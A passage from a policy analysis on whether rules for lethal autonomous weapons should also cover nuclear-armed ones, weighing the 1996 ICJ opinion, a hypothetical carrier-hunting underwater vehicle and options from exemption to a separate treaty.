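The argument for including nuclear weapons is that software that searches a sea and selects a ship works the same way whether the warhead is conventional or nuclear. Hruby and Miller reasoned this way when they applied a general definition of lethal autonomous weapons to nuclear ones. In Geneva, France wanted a broad and technologically neutral description, and Norway argued that states can more easily narrow a broad description later than widen a narrow one. Neither country was discussing nuclear weapons, but nothing in their reasoning excludes such weapons.

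The software has to be more reliable if the warhead is nuclear, which is a reason for stricter rules on nuclear weapons. Suppose a wrong strike with a conventional torpedo is 10 times as bad as a missed carrier. By the formula used earlier, the torpedo should strike only if the probability that its target is a carrier is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If a nuclear warhead makes a wrong strike 1,000 times as bad as a missed carrier, the threshold rises to 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 per cent. A target that is 95 per cent likely to be a carrier would therefore justify the conventional strike but not the nuclear one.

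A more awkward objection is that including nuclear weapons could weaken the standard that applies to them. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that the United States reserves the phrase "human control" for nuclear decisions and in March 2026 proposed "good faith human judgement and care" for LAWS instead. If a single standard had to cover both kinds of weapon, states might adopt the weaker one. Drafters could prevent this by making the LAWS rules a minimum and stating that stricter promises on nuclear weapons remain in force.

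Supporters of inclusion can also point out that an exemption would free the most destructive weapons from the new rules. Varella (2025), in *Disarmament is Always the Smartest Choice*, warned of a "massive regulatory gap" if a narrow description left out many autonomous weapons, although the dispute then was about lethality. Varella (2025), in *Make It or Break It*, uses the example of nuclear weapons to argue that the longer states take to prohibit a weapon, the more entrenched it becomes in military doctrine and the economy. If that is right, states should act on autonomous nuclear weapons before anyone depends on them.

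Exempting nuclear weapons would leave a smaller gap than it seems, because the Geneva description already excludes weapons with preset targets. A navy also seems very unlikely to put nuclear warheads on its torpedoes just to escape a rule on software. Abuse is more likely during development, if the final rules cover that stage. A government could describe a search vehicle as a nuclear project, perfect the software outside the rules, and fit a conventional warhead later.

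### What the law already requires

Humanitarian law already governs all weapons, so supporters of inclusion can argue that nuclear weapons should not be treated separately. The main authority is the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion, which responded to the UN General Assembly's question of whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance.

The court's opinion was advisory, so it does not bind states. The judges agreed unanimously that any use of nuclear weapons must be compatible with humanitarian law. They split seven to seven on what follows from this, and the president's casting vote broke the tie. The court concluded that using nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to the law of war, but that it could not say whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with the survival of a state at stake.

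Russia, Britain and the United States had all accepted in the proceedings that the law of war applies to nuclear weapons, so there is some common ground to build on. Nautilus Institute's *Law Targeting and Nuclear Operations* tries to describe this common ground by setting out rules that all states, including the nuclear ones, are believed to accept.

In an argument especially relevant to the carrier-hunting vehicle, Britain told the court that a low-yield nuclear weapon used against warships on the high seas might cause comparatively few civilian casualties. The court replied that no state defending such limited uses had explained the precise circumstances that would justify them, or whether they would escalate. Autonomy makes those circumstances even harder to specify, because the people who launch a vehicle that searches for days do not know where it will explode.

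But the fact that existing law covers nuclear weapons does not prove that new rules should. The law of war does not limit how many hours a weapon may search, or specifically require a way to switch it off. A nuclear state could therefore use the British distinction again and accept the existing principles for its nuclear weapons but not the additional rules on LAWS.

Much then depends on whether the rules on LAWS are new, and governments disagree about that. Türkiye said on 31 August that, as it understood the chair's explanation, the text restated existing obligations and created nothing new. The Red Cross committee had argued in March that the text should also add specific measures for the problems that autonomous weapons cause. If Türkiye is right, the British distinction does not exempt nuclear weapons, because the existing rules already apply to them. The more Russia and the United States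 insist that existing law already restrains autonomous weapons well enough, the harder it becomes for them to argue that the same restraints do not apply to nuclear ones.

The court also refused to draw legal conclusions about the use of nuclear weapons from the lack of substantive debate on them at the conference that negotiated Additional Protocol I. Lawyers should be just as cautious about drawing conclusions from the near-silence on nuclear weapons in Geneva.

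### One vehicle, two warheads

Suppose a navy has 20 identical underwater vehicles that search for aircraft carriers. All of them run the same targeting software, but 18 carry conventional warheads and two carry nuclear ones.

With an exemption, the LAWS rules would cover only the 18 conventional vehicles. The navy could leave the two nuclear vehicles without a timer that disarms the warhead, or let them search for longer. But a spy who learned which vehicles lacked a timer would know which were nuclear. Some nuclear states refuse to confirm or deny where their nuclear weapons are, so the navy might prefer to fit the same safeguards to all 20. A less scrupulous navy could instead hint that any of the vehicles might be nuclear, and no outsider could prove that the rules applied to a particular one.

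Inclusion avoids this problem, because nobody has to know which warhead is on board. But rules written for conventional weapons may be too weak for the nuclear vehicles. Suppose the conventional warhead endangers ships within 100 metres and the nuclear one endangers ships within 3 km. The nuclear warhead's danger area is then about 28 km² (π × 3²), which is 900 times the conventional warhead's 0.03 km² (π × 0.1²). Correctly identifying the carrier is most of what the conventional vehicle's software has to do, but the nuclear vehicle's software would also have to establish that there was no ferry within 3 km. A test of carrier recognition alone would not check for this.

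Neither approach helps an opponent who detects one of the vehicles and cannot tell whether it carries a nuclear or conventional warhead. Only a rule against using the same vehicle for both roles would help, and it would be hard to negotiate because weapons such as China's CJ-10 cruise missile can already carry either warhead, according to Saalman.

Still, one vehicle can follow different rules depending on its load, as in the American plan for the B-21. Under that plan, the stricter rule applies when the aircraft carries nuclear weapons, whereas an exemption would give nuclear missions the looser rule. The example of the 20 vehicles therefore supports common minimum rules, with further requirements for those carrying nuclear weapons.

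Exemptions other than a nuclear one could also matter. Saalman quotes a paper India submitted to the expert group in May 2025, which proposed excluding uncrewed vehicles from any framework. Taken literally, the proposal would exempt all 20.

### Between exemption and inclusion

States have several options besides simply exempting or including nuclear weapons. The table applies these options to the same search vehicle with a conventional warhead and with a nuclear one, and adds a full exemption and the 2017 treaty for comparison. The first three rows assume that states also agree on LAWS rules for conventional weapons.

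| Course | Conventional warhead | Nuclear warhead | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | LAWS rules | Existing law and national promises only | Outsiders cannot tell which vehicles are exempt |
| Separate nuclear agreement | LAWS rules | Nuclear rules | Nuclear states have to negotiate it |
| Clause that leaves the law on nuclear weapons as it is | LAWS rules | Disputed | Each state can read it differently |
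| Treaty outside the CCW that covers all warheads | Treaty rules, for parties | Treaty rules, for parties | Nuclear states would probably stay out |
| 2017 nuclear ban | No effect | Banned for parties | No nuclear-armed state has joined |

A separate nuclear agreement could start as a set of matching national declarations that only people will choose nuclear targets. It would work best if it used the Geneva description of LAWS. Otherwise the same vehicle with the same software could count as autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on whether it carried a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

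The 2005 convention against nuclear terrorism contains a good model for a neutral clause. It states that it does not address whether states may legally use nuclear weapons, and all five permanent members of the Security Council have joined it. A similar clause in a LAWS agreement would ease the worry that the agreement implies approval of other nuclear weapons, and would allow the nuclear states to sign without changing their legal position.

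Whether a clause on nuclear weapons exempted them would depend on its exact wording. A clause stating that the agreement has no effect on nuclear weapons would exempt them, while one stating that the agreement does not weaken other rules on nuclear weapons would still allow the LAWS rules to apply to them. The British declaration on Additional Protocol I preserves other law on nuclear weapons but also states that the protocol's new rules do not affect them. Diplomats who wanted to preserve other law without creating an exemption would have to leave out the second part.

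A treaty outside the CCW would give its drafters the most freedom. SIPRI's *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025) advises states that want an instrument to build on the Geneva text, whatever forum they prefer. If the treaty had no link to the CCW, drafters who wanted a nuclear exemption would have to write one. But major powers would be absent. Russia has called discussion in other forums counterproductive, and Britain considers the CCW uniquely suited to the subject, according to the United Nations transcript from September.

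A treaty without the nuclear states could not limit their arsenals directly, and it would add little for countries that have already joined the 2017 ban. It could make a difference for countries in neither group, such as Belgium, Germany and Italy, which have no nuclear weapons of their own but are widely believed to host American nuclear bombs. All three joined the call for negotiations on 31 August, and they could promise not to host nuclear weapons that choose their own targets. Crews drop the present bombs on targets that people have chosen, so the promise would require no change now, but it would rule out hosting an autonomous replacement.
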